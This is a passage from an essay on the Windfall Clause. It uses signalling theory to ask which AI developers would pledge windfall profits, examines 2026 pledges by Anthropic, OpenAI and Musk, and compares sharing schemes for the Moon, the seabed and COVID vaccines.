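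That conclusion is a little too strong for real companies. Investors hear the same promises as the public, so a developer has some reason not to sound too generous. Crawford and Sobel (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982) showed that a speaker with private information may reveal only the broad range in which the truth lies. Talk might therefore separate developers that plan to share a lot from those that plan to share very little, but a spoken promise of 15% is weak evidence that a developer plans to share more than one that promises 12%. Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

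Signing a Windfall Clause is more than cheap talk, even when its expected cost is low, because the distributor could sue a signatory that didn't pay and outsiders could check the company's profits in its accounts.

Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $100 million, and signs a contract to give half of any prize to a hospital. The promise has an expected cost of $5. It shows almost nothing about how generous the ticket holder is, since many people would sign it for a small reward. But if the ticket wins, the hospital is owed $50 million. Similarly, outsiders learn little about a laggard's intentions from its binding pledge, but they have a real claim if the firm wins.

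This distinction partly answers the critics, because the public doesn't need to know whether a signatory is sincere if a court can make it pay. Sincerity matters more when the pledge is voluntary, the firm can revoke it, or the winner is powerful enough to resist a court.

### Can a low-cost promise be a costly signal?

O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that signing would also show something about a firm's character. Critics had accused technology companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles that changed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a signatory would send a "convincing, costly signal" that it intends to develop AI ethically. In their legal argument, however, they say the expected cost would probably be very low for any signatory.

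These claims are compatible if the cost comes from breaking the promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. These include "tying hands", which means making public commitments, and "sunk costs", which are commitments whose costs are included from the start. A Windfall Clause ties a firm's hands. Signing costs little, but a firm that later refused to pay could face a lawsuit and public anger.

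Spence's condition is harder to meet. Signing reveals that a firm is willing to share only if signing would be too expensive for a firm that isn't. O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to attract firms by benefiting them more than it costs them, and they expect this to work even for firms that care only about profit. If they are right about a particular firm, its signature can't show that it cares about anything else, because it would have signed for profit alone.

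What signing tells outsiders depends on the firm's chance of winning. For a laggard with a 1% chance and a windfall 41 years away, signing costs little and so proves little. For a leader with a 30% chance, signing costs enough to separate willing firms from most unwilling ones, unless it also brings very large benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues go too far in claiming, about signatories in general, both that signing costs little and that it is a costly signal. The first claim fits the firms they could most easily recruit, and the second fits the firms they would most like to have.

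Even a leading developer's signature is mainly evidence about what it will do with its money. O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a signal of ethical development, but ethical development also includes things such as safety and honesty. A company could be generous with its profits and careless with its models, and signing costs a careless company no more than a careful one. They also discuss the worry that signing could make things worse through "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. They think the clause is worthwhile despite that risk, but the risk is another reason not to treat a signature as proof of good character in general.

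### What investors learn when owners keep or sell shares

Investors face a similar problem because founders know more about their company than outsiders do. The economists Hayne Leland and David Pyle argued in 1977 that founders show confidence in their business by keeping a large stake. Keeping it is risky because most of the founders' wealth then depends on one company. Founders who know the company is good have more reason to accept that risk, so investors can treat a large stake as a favourable sign.

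In 1984, Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf studied companies that sell new shares. Suppose investors think a company's shares are equally likely to be worth $150 or $50, and so pay $100. Managers who know the shares are worth $150 would rather wait, because selling at $100 gives the buyer a bargain at the existing shareholders' expense. Managers who know they are worth $50 are glad to sell. Investors understand this, so they lower the price they will pay when a company announces a sale.

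A firm that signs a Windfall Clause promises part of its future gains in return for goodwill rather than cash. If the public gives every signatory the same goodwill, signing is most attractive to managers who privately think the gains will never come.

Suppose investors give a developer a 10% chance of winning, but its managers know the chance is really either 1% or 19%. With payments 41 years away, the pledge has an expected cost of $649 million at 1% and $12.3 billion at 19%. If signing is worth $1 billion to the firm, managers will sign only if the chance is 1%. Investors who realized this would lower their estimate for a firm that signed from 10% to 1%. The value they put on its possible windfall, before deducting the pledge, would fall from $66.5 billion to about $6.7 billion. That loss of roughly $60 billion is more than ninety times the $649 million expected cost of the pledge. Managers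 who cared about the current share price would then refuse to sign even if they knew the firm's odds were poor.

Real investors would probably react much less strongly, because they have other evidence about a company's prospects and know that managers sign for reasons besides money. A founder's personal pledge is particularly hard to interpret as a sign of pessimism. Someone who expects to have a hundred billion dollars may give most of it away because there is little left to buy, in which case the pledge would be a sign of confidence.

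Companies also have better ways to show strength. The Nobel Prize's page *A. Michael Spence* gives the example of dividends, which a firm may pay to show that it is profitable. A dividend uses cash now, and a struggling company can least afford that. A Windfall Clause costs a company nothing until its profits become enormous, so signing is easier for a struggling company than for a strong one, which is the opposite of what a signal of strength requires.

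### A promise to share trillions can sound like a boast

O'Keefe and colleagues think a signature is evidence that a firm has modest prospects. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, because a company that promises to share trillions of dollars seems to expect to have them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the public may react more instinctively and that politicians may start watching the company more closely. They also point out that technology entrepreneurs already talk openly about the vast gains AI could bring, so the clause would add little to what people have heard.

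Both interpretations can be right, depending on what people thought of the company before. A bakery would earn no goodwill by signing a Windfall Clause, because nobody expects a bakery to earn profits of more than 1% of world output. A company gains from signing only if people can imagine it succeeding on that scale. Signing may therefore suggest that an unknown AI start-up is a more serious contender than people had assumed, or that managers at the company everyone expects to win are less sure of it.

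The boast gives laggards another reason to sign. A start-up that wants people to think of it as a future giant can get that publicity for almost nothing, while a real leader may prefer not to remind politicians how large it could become. If this motive is common, the list of signatories is even less useful as a guide to who will win.

### Why safety-branded firms may sign whatever their odds

Customers may have chosen a safety-branded firm because of its reputation for responsibility, and staff may have turned down other offers to work there. Any donors or mission-minded investors probably expect it to share its gains. Such a firm gets more from signing than an ordinary competitor and has more to lose by refusing. Spence allows for this in another footnote, where he says that any other returns from an action should be added to the reward for signalling.

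O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect these returns. They think goodwill matters most to highly visible firms that sell directly to the public, and they cite protests by researchers at Google and Microsoft as evidence that many AI specialists prefer responsible employers. These arguments are about companies in general and don't show that safety-branded developers gain more than others. That seems likely, though, because people who care about responsibility are the most likely to buy from such a firm or work for it.

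Suppose signing is worth $1 billion to an ordinary firm and $5 billion to a safety-branded one. With payments 41 years away, the ordinary firm signs only if its chance of winning is below 1.5%, while the safety-branded firm signs if its chance is up to 7.7%. If both have a 5% chance, the pledge has an expected cost of $3.2 billion for each, and only the safety-branded firm signs. Outsiders would be wrong to take its signature as a sign of weak prospects, because the ordinary firm has the same chance of winning.

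The extra reward doesn't prove that the firm is sincere. A company that cares only about its image has the same reason to sign as one whose founders believe in sharing, as long as customers and staff can't tell the difference. The cost also still matters to the firm. If a safety-branded leader with a 30% chance of winning cared only about money, it would need a benefit of more than $19.5 billion to sign.

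Outsiders would learn more from a safety-branded firm's refusal than from its signature, because they expect it to sign. If it refuses, its managers may think a windfall is likely or close. With payments ten years away, a $5 billion benefit from signing covers the cost of the pledge only if the firm's chance of winning is below about 0.3%. The managers may also have practical objections, such as doubts about who would spend the money, or they may care less about sharing than their customers believe.

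## Which AI developers have made pledges so far?

By December 2026, two leading AI companies had publicly made some kind of benefit-sharing offer. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and OpenAI has proposed a fund that would pay the public a return on the growth of AI companies in general. Neither offer works like a Windfall Clause. The critics expect the developers closest to a windfall to be the least willing to promise any of it away, and how much these offers count against that view depends on their terms.

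### Who counts as a leader

Nobody can directly observe a firm's chance of earning a windfall. The obvious substitutes are model capability, revenue, computing power and market value, which produce somewhat different estimates.

Capability is the measure closest to what matters, but also the least stable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had a poor summer, when people disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Capability rankings can change several times a year, while a pledge may have to last for decades.

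Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. At that rate, it would bring in about $68 billion a year, roughly half of Alphabet's 2025 profit. Most of Alphabet's money comes from advertising, so its profit is a poor guide to how well its AI is doing, but that profit lets Google keep spending on AI through years of losses.

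Anthropic's profits are still small. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin for the quarter as 11%, which implies a profit of about $7.5 billion a year. The lowest charge in the Windfall Clause now begins at annual profits of about $128 billion, so Anthropic would have to earn about seventeen times as much before it owed anything.

Companies that own their data centres and chips have an advantage in computing power, and Anthropic mostly rents. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026, more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate, so even a company that leads the field can be at real risk of running out of money.

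Market value is the closest to a direct estimate, because investors are betting on both the likelihood and the size of success. At the $83 offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, counting all the shares and options that existed in June. The market values of Alphabet and SpaceX, though, also include the value of their search and rocket businesses.

Together, these measures put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the leaders. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, is harder to rank. The ranking is also less clear because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%, according to Zinner. If Anthropic earned a windfall, those two companies' combined claim on it would be more than five times the public fund's.

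### Anthropic's 5%

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed to go public. In the announcement, it said the 5% transfer was subject to stockholder approval. In the filing, it said it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the filing, found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing and could not confirm whether one took place.

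At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. That is roughly a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, or about $9 for every person alive. Anthropic sold new shares when it went public, which reduced the fund's stake to around 4.6% of the company, if nothing else has changed.

In the 2060 example, the Windfall Clause had an expected cost of $19.5 billion for a firm with a 30% chance of winning. Anthropic's block is worth more than three times that, but the clause would take 9.8% of the value of a developer with no other business, about twice the proportion Anthropic has set aside.

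Shareholders bear the cost only when the shares leave Anthropic's control, and so far they haven't. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, and does not count the shares as outstanding while the fund holds them. Until the board approves a governance structure, it decides how to distribute the money. It may donate the shares, transfer them to someone else or sell them, according to passages Token Runner quotes from the filing.

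Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future." He also pointed out that an LLC can make payments a charity can't, such as giving money to individuals, which makes it less clear how the public benefits. Anthropic says it chose an LLC for this flexibility, and that possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

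An LLC also has no minimum annual payout, whereas a private foundation has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $3.5 billion for a $70 billion fund. An LLC can disclose less about what it does, too. But Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so it can't be accused of setting up the fund for an immediate write-off, and it has a modest financial reason to give the shares away eventually.

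Giving the shares to an independent charity would also mean giving up votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the fund's class of shares carries no general vote, but these shares usually convert to voting stock when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. This is unlikely to worry the co-founders much, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote regardless of who holds the other shares.

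The board that controls the fund does not answer to the co-founders alone. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders choose another three, in a vote where the co-founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't direct the company's everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board.

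The trust makes it somewhat harder for the founders to treat the fund as their own, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance has a say in the spending. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, the distributor could take a signatory to court. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while it kept control and resisted disclosure. His complaint about control is fair on the terms published so far. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance, and an independent board with a spending schedule would address much of that complaint.

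### The part that grows with success

Anthropic's board can also make a 2% addition to the fund each time the share price reaches a milestone. The milestones start from the offer price, and each is 50% above the last. To reach one, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their ten-day average must also be above it. Trading began in November 2026, so the board can't make the first addition before spring 2027.

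The table applies these rules to the $83 offer price. For simplicity, it uses the June share count throughout and ignores any new shares.

| Share price | Value of company | Value of the original 5% | Most the board could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | None |
| $124.50 | $2.1 trillion | $105 billion | $42 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.2 trillion | $158 billion | $127 billion |
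| $280.13 | $4.7 trillion | $237 billion | $285 billion |

If the board always added the full amount, the fund would own about 11% of the company at the third milestone. Like the Windfall Clause's brackets, this would give the public a larger proportion as the company becomes more successful. But the clause would oblige a winner to pay the higher rate, while Anthropic's board can decline.

By the third milestone, the optional part would be worth more than the original 5%. The last 2% alone would cost shareholders about $95 billion. Anthropic committed itself to the part whose cost it could foresee and left its future directors to decide on the part that becomes expensive after a win, which is what the critics would expect of a leader. The choice may also have an innocent explanation, since a board might reasonably want to know what the fund had achieved before giving it another $95 billion.

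Anthropic compares the milestones to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The additions cost outside shareholders less than the table suggests if Anthropic's executives would otherwise have received such awards, but nobody can check what Anthropic would have paid them.

### The claim that a fifth of the company serves the public

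Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will be "dedicated to the public good". Only 5% of that is the new fund. The rest is the co-founders' personal pledges and a programme in which the company matches shares that staff promise to charity. About half of employees take part.

Token Runner notes that Anthropic did not say how the remaining 15% is split, but we can estimate it roughly. The seven co-founders reportedly held about $99 billion of stock. If that figure assumes a price near $83, they own about 7% of the company, and 80% of their holdings is nearly 6%. Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts would then make up the other 9% or so.

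Other shareholders bear the cost of the fund and the matching gifts, but not of the co-founders' pledges or the shares that employees promise from their own pay. Matching cost the company $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. The headline figure of 20% therefore fairly describes how much stock might go to good causes, but it is a poor measure of what the company itself has promised.

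It also combines promises of different strength. The fund already holds its shares, while the co-founders can revoke their pledges. A co-founder who keeps the promise decides which causes receive the money, so the public does not have the kind of claim on it that the Windfall Clause was meant to create.

The co-founders may well be sincere. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven, said philanthropy was built into how they believe the company should be run, as Fortune (2026) reported. The 80% pledge is also easier to keep than it sounds, because the remaining fifth of $99 billion would leave the co-founders with an average of $2.8 billion each.

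### OpenAI's proposal and Musk's promise

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and distribute the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. OpenAI did not commit a block of its own shares by publishing this policy proposal, and the expected cost to OpenAI is close to nothing unless somebody creates the fund.

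If a government did create one, OpenAI would presumably have to contribute along with its rivals. A leader has an obvious reason to prefer this to making its own pledge, because a rule that covers everyone does not put it at a disadvantage. The proposal may be sincere, but outsiders can learn very little from it about what OpenAI would give up alone.

A reported offer of between 1% and 5% of OpenAI's own equity would be much closer to what Anthropic has done, but an offer becomes a pledge only when the company names a recipient and a date. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked to both Republican and Democratic lawmakers about sharing equity in AI companies.

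The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has made a more definite promise. Earlier in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation committed $1 billion to expanding its grants. This is real money, but it is a fixed sum that would stay the same if OpenAI earned a windfall. (The foundation also owns part of OpenAI, under an older arrangement that replaced the company's cap on investors' profits.)

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, promised to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The country has about 73 million people under 18, so the gift would cost $7.3 billion if a share were priced at, say, $100. It would cost SpaceX's other shareholders nothing if Musk gave his own shares, but issuing new ones would dilute their stakes.

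The children would own the shares outright, so Musk would lose control of those shares, which is more than Anthropic has given up so far. But one share per child is a small stake, and a public statement like this is easy to abandon.

| Promise | Size | When it takes effect | Who controls the money | What holds the giver to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders, from the company's founding | 80% of their shares | When they choose to give | The co-founders | Reputation, since they can revoke it |
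| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | 5% of the company | Shares already in the fund, with no set date for spending them | Anthropic's board | The board's own decisions |
| Additions to Anthropic's fund | Up to 2% each time | Each 50% rise in the share price | Anthropic's board | Nothing, since they are optional |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $1 billion | As it makes grants | The foundation | A public commitment |
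| OpenAI's wealth fund proposal, April 2026 | A stake across many companies | If somebody creates the fund | Undecided | Nothing yet |
| Musk, October 2026 | One SpaceX share per American child | 2027 | The children or their families | A public statement |

None of these promises depends on profit reaching a given share of gross world product, so none is a Windfall Clause in the original sense. They are therefore limited evidence of whether a likely winner would sign one. Anthropic's fund shows that at least one likely winner has promised something, but all of them might still refuse a binding contract for 20% or 50% of a windfall.

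### Do leaders promise less than newcomers?

A narrower version of the critics' claim fits these facts better. Perhaps leading developers do make pledges but keep them small, fixed and under their own control, while newcomers promise much larger fractions.

The clearest example of a newcomer is David Silver, who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind and later founded the AI company Ineffable Intelligence. He has promised to give away all of his personal gains from the company. Compared with Anthropic's 5%, his pledge looks like strong support for the narrower claim.

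But this compares a person with a company. Silver has promised 100% of his own gains and Anthropic's co-founders have promised 80% of theirs, so between individuals the gap between the newcomer and the leader is quite small. To compare the companies, we would need to know what Ineffable Intelligence itself has promised on behalf of its other shareholders, because a founder's personal pledge doesn't bind them.

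The dates of the pledges are better evidence for the critics. Anthropic says its co-founders made their 80% pledge when they founded the company. It had no product then, and a windfall was a remote prospect. The company promised 5% only after it had become one of the most valuable in the world. OpenAI also promised a larger fraction early on than it did later. When it was young, it adopted a profit cap that would have sent everything above the limit to a charitable purpose.

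This pattern could arise even if nobody became less generous. A new company belongs mostly to its founders, who can promise their own shares without asking anybody. By the time it becomes a leader, it has thousands of shareholders, to whom its directors owe duties. Anthropic's directors could not have promised 80% of the company in 2026 even if they had wanted to.

Dilution shrinks early pledges too. Suppose founders own 90% of a new company and pledge 80% of their shares, which is 72% of the business. If they later sell so much of the company to investors that they own only 7%, the same pledge covers less than 6%. The public's prospective share has fallen by more than nine tenths, though the founders have kept their word. A pledge expressed as a fraction of the founders' wealth is therefore likely to cover the largest share of the company on the day they make it.

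The evidence best supports the part of the narrower claim about control. Anthropic's board controls the company's fund, and its co-founders control their own giving. Musk is a partial exception, if he delivers the shares. But newcomers aren't obviously different. Founders who pledge personal gains usually choose the charities too, so donors in general may want to keep control, and this may have little to do with who is winning.

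The evidence suggests that leading developers have promised less as companies than founders have promised from their own fortunes, and that the most expensive parts of those promises are optional. It is much less certain whether the odds of winning caused this, because a company's form changes as its odds improve.

### Political pressure as a rival explanation

Leading developers might also pledge because of public and government pressure. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported the announcement in the context of increasingly negative reactions to AI, and Anthropic said the fund might address problems such as disruption to workers' lives.

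This explanation is compatible with developers weighing the costs and benefits of signing, because political pressure raises the benefits. It probably raises them most for companies that legislators have heard of, which would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI made offers while most small developers could stay quiet without drawing attention.

In the example with a thousand firms, a leader's signature was good evidence of willingness only because few unwilling leaders signed. If pressure gets more of them to sign, outsiders should treat a leader's signature as weaker evidence.

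A reported White House request for AI companies to contribute equity voluntarily would be a more direct form of pressure. A company that depends on the government for contracts and permission to release its products may not feel free to refuse. It might also expect that giving up 5% now will protect it from being forced to give up 20% later. Either way, the public could end up with a real stake, but the officials who asked for it would deserve part of the credit.

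The timing fits an explanation based on pressure, since Anthropic's announcement and Musk's promise came within two days of each other in October. The stock-market listing could also explain the timing. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing the fund before the listing helped investors know what they were buying. A company that had intended to create such a fund for years would also have had good reason to do it that month, so we can't tell the motives apart from the date alone.

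The choice of beneficiaries may be better evidence of whether political pressure explains the pledges. Bostrom's original idea was to share a windfall with all of humanity, most of whom can't vote in American elections. Musk's promise covers only children in the United States, as one would expect if it were meant to please American voters. Anthropic has left open whom its fund will help. If nearly all the money goes to American workers, political pressure will seem a more likely explanation than it does now.

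The co-founders made their 80% pledge long before most politicians had heard of Anthropic, so their beliefs, or the small expected cost of the promise at the time, explain it better than political pressure does. The company's 5% pledge probably had several causes, likely including politics.

### A very small number of cases

Anthropic is the only one of these leading developers known to have transferred a definite share of itself to a fund for the public. It is also the one most closely associated with safety, and the critics predicted that safety-branded firms would sign. Its pledge is therefore much weaker evidence against their argument than the same pledge from a company with an ordinary reputation would be.

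To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the critics would have given a safety-branded leader a 70% chance of making a pledge like Anthropic's, and their opponents 90%. Someone who began with no preference between the two views should now favour the opponents by only nine to seven. If an ordinary leader had made the same pledge, and the two sides had put the chances at 10% and 50%, the odds would be five to one in the opponents' favour.

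OpenAI and SpaceX would be better tests because safety is less central to how the public sees them, but OpenAI's main offer is still a proposal and Musk's is a promise for next year. If OpenAI hands over 5% of its equity to an independent body, the critics' claim about which developers sign pledges will be much harder to defend.

Google's position matters even more because it has the profits to pay a large pledge, has a search business that would survive without AI, and depends less than Anthropic on customers and staff who chose the company for its principles. Google promised about 1% of its equity and profits in 2004, but that was before the present AI race, so it isn't evidence of what Google would give up now. A binding promise from Google to share a windfall would be strong evidence against adverse selection. If Google, Meta, Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers all declined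 to make one, Anthropic would look like the exception that the critics had allowed for, a developer whose brand is built on safety.

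## Who signed sharing agreements in space, seabed mining, vaccines and chemicals?

AI developers have made too few pledges to show what kind of company signs them, but other fields have a longer record. Since 1979, governments have negotiated treaties to share the wealth of the Moon and the deep seabed, drug companies have promised to sell vaccines without profit, and chemical companies have signed a joint code of conduct. In each field, some potential signatories had much more to lose by signing than others.

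### No leading space power joined the Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning those resources while they are still in the ground. The parties must set up an international system to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible". One of its purposes is an "equitable sharing" of the benefits among all parties, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped explore the Moon.

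The Moon Agreement sets only the principle of sharing and leaves the percentages until mining is close, when everyone will know which countries can do it. In 1979, a country with a strong space programme therefore couldn't tell whether joining would eventually cost it a small fee or most of the proceeds. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, sets its rates while nobody knows which developer will win.

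The likely winners were the United States, which had landed twelve people on the Moon, and the Soviet Union, which had used robots to bring back soil. The agreement followed a Soviet initiative, according to *Moon Agreement*, a treaty guide from NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Neither country joined, which the International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes mainly to the common-heritage clause.

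The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to take effect but didn't get them until 1984, from Chile, the Philippines, Uruguay, the Netherlands and Austria. It had 17 parties at the start of 2025, compared with 116 for the more general Outer Space Treaty of 1967, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the Moon Agreement. France and India signed it in the early 1980s but have never ratified it, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, found no party that launches its own astronauts or plans to.

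The leading space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement, as critics of benefit-sharing pledges would expect, but so did most of the countries with no hope of mining the Moon. Joining would have required almost nothing of those countries, but they would also have gained almost nothing, because the powers most likely to have something to share had not joined.

The leaders' refusal also fits poorly with the prediction by O'Keefe and colleagues that firms would sign readily while the payments were remote. Moon mining was decades away in 1979, and the United States and the Soviet Union still refused. Governments may discount the future less steeply than companies do, and they may have cared more about the principle of ownership than about the money. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010), three specialists in space law, argue that most criticism of the agreement is unjustified and that almost all of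 it is aimed at the common-heritage principle. If they are right, the leaders overestimated what they would lose by joining. Vague terms can still deter a leader that would lose little, because governments and companies act on the losses they fear.

The United States later promoted principles that suited it better, the Artemis Accords. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and take on no duty to share the proceeds. The Accords reached 60 signatories in January 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026). Saudi Arabia, which had joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, signed the Accords and then withdrew from the agreement, effective January 2024. It gave no reason, according to Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Australia,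 Mexico and the Netherlands have remained in both.

Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement by giving a year's notice, but an AI developer that had signed a Windfall Clause could not leave as easily. The Moon Agreement is therefore better evidence about who joins a sharing scheme than about whether members would pay. A leading AI developer could still copy the American approach by offering a weaker scheme that smaller firms find more useful to join.

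### Cheaper terms brought most industrial countries into seabed mining rules

In the 1970s, groups of companies from the United States, Western Europe, Canada and Japan explored ways to mine the deep ocean floor for lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. For a time, a new industry seemed close. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there.

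The original seabed mining terms were far more specific than those of the Moon Agreement and much harsher than those of the Windfall Clause. A company had to survey enough seabed for two mines and let the Authority keep half of that area for itself or for developing countries. It also had to offer to sell its mining technology to the Authority's own mining company.

The company could then pay either a charge on the value of the metal, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profit from mining. Once it had recovered its investment, that share was 40% of profit up to a 10% return, 50% of profit between 10% and 20%, and 70% of anything higher. A mine earning a 30% return would have owed 16 percentage points of that, or just over half its profit, on top of the smaller charge. By comparison, the Windfall Clause takes 9.8% of profit in the 2060 example.

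In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention and four, including the United States, voted against. In July, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to the forced sale of technology, to limits on production, and to rules that gave the United States too little say and let other countries amend the terms without its consent. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed, but none had ratified by 1993, when the convention received the sixtieth ratification needed to bring it into force. Nearly all the countries that had ratified by then were developing ones.

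Negotiators then rewrote the mining rules in a 1994 implementing agreement, which removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the fixed schedule of profit shares. The agreement required future payments to be similar to those for mining on land, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997.

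This is the best historical evidence that leaders will sign sharing agreements if their obligations are reduced enough. It also shows what the public can lose, since the rewritten rules no longer guaranteed it any particular share.

Metal prices had also fallen, and seabed mining looked much further off than it had in the 1970s, so the expected cost of joining would have dropped even under the old terms. Besides mining, the convention covers navigation, fishing and national boundaries at sea, which gave countries with no interest in mining strong reasons to join. An AI developer that signs a Windfall Clause gets no comparable benefit unless a government combines the pledge with something the company needs.

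The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on whether to ratify it or the convention. Since 1983, the country has accepted most of the convention's rules outside seabed mining as customary law. Its ships therefore have the same freedom of navigation as members' ships, even though the country has no duty to share mining proceeds.

In April 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit. The firm already held exploration rights from the International Seabed Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, but an American permit offered a way to mine without the Authority's permission. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, and the Authority was still negotiating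 royalties.

After more than 40 years of diplomacy, one powerful country outside the system was therefore enough to give companies a way around it. A benefit-sharing pledge among AI developers would have a similar weakness if profitable work could move to a developer that had never signed, or to a country whose courts would not enforce the pledge.

### A front-runner promised not to profit from its vaccine

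The COVID-19 vaccine race is closer to the AI race because the competitors were companies that had to decide within months. A promise to sell without profit, like a Windfall Clause, also costs nothing if the product fails. Johnson & Johnson made such a promise on 30 March 2020, and AstraZeneca made one a month later. In July, executives from Pfizer, Moderna and Merck told a committee of the US Congress that they would not sell their vaccines at cost.

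The table shows where each company stood when it announced its policy. The sales figures come from the companies' annual results.

| Company | Position in the race at the time | Policy | Vaccine sales in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Front-runner, with human trials under way | No profit during the pandemic | $4.0 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | Human trials still months away | No profit on emergency pandemic use | $2.4 billion |
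| Pfizer | Front-runner, about to start its final trial | For profit | $36.8 billion |
| Moderna | Front-runner, about to start its final trial | For profit | $17.7 billion |
| Merck | Human trials not yet started | For profit | None |

The two companies that promised not to profit had far lower sales than Pfizer and Moderna, which seems to support the critics. But AstraZeneca's sales were low partly because it kept its promise, so they are a poor guide to how likely it seemed to win when it made the promise.

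The University of Oxford, which had invented AstraZeneca's vaccine, gave it to the first volunteers on 23 April 2020, a week before announcing its partnership with the company. In June, the World Health Organization's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said it was probably the leading candidate. Regulators later linked the vaccine to rare blood clots, and AstraZeneca never obtained authorisation in the United States. Merck was well behind when it declined to sell at cost, and it abandoned its vaccines in January 2021. The critics would predict the opposite of what happened, since AstraZeneca made the promise as a front-runner and Merck refused while it was behind.

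AstraZeneca made the promise as part of its deal with Oxford. The university's licensing policy for COVID-19 inventions, published that April, favoured licences that would let many manufacturers supply products free, at cost or at a small margin during the pandemic. Oxford instead gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights, on condition that it made no profit during the pandemic and never made a profit in low- and middle-income countries. The deal gave AstraZeneca, which had little experience with vaccines, one of the most promising candidates in the world. The promise shows what the company would accept in return for the vaccine, but is much weaker evidence of whether it would have given up the profit otherwise.

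AstraZeneca's promise was expensive. It charged about $4 a dose in its early contracts, while Pfizer charged $19.50 in its first American contract, for 100 million doses. The difference was about $15.5 billion for every billion doses, although AstraZeneca probably couldn't have charged as much as Pfizer, because its vaccine was less effective in trials. Governments also took on some of the risk. The United States alone offered AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion in May 2020.

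Moderna and Pfizer had different reasons for refusing to promise that they wouldn't profit from their vaccines. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so nearly all its value depended on the vaccine, and the promise would have given most of that value away. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which did make the promise, could rely on income from their other medicines. Pfizer could have too, but it had turned down American government money for developing its vaccine and was risking its own. Among AI developers, Google is more like Pfizer, and a laboratory that sells only AI is more like Moderna.

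AstraZeneca had some control over when its promise not to profit from its vaccine during the pandemic would end. In October 2020, the *Financial Times* reported that a contract with a Brazilian manufacturer allowed the company to declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021. In November 2021, the company said it would make a modest profit on new orders. The World Health Organization did not end the global health emergency until May 2023. AI developers could write similar terms into a pledge, for example by reserving the right to decide what counts as a windfall.

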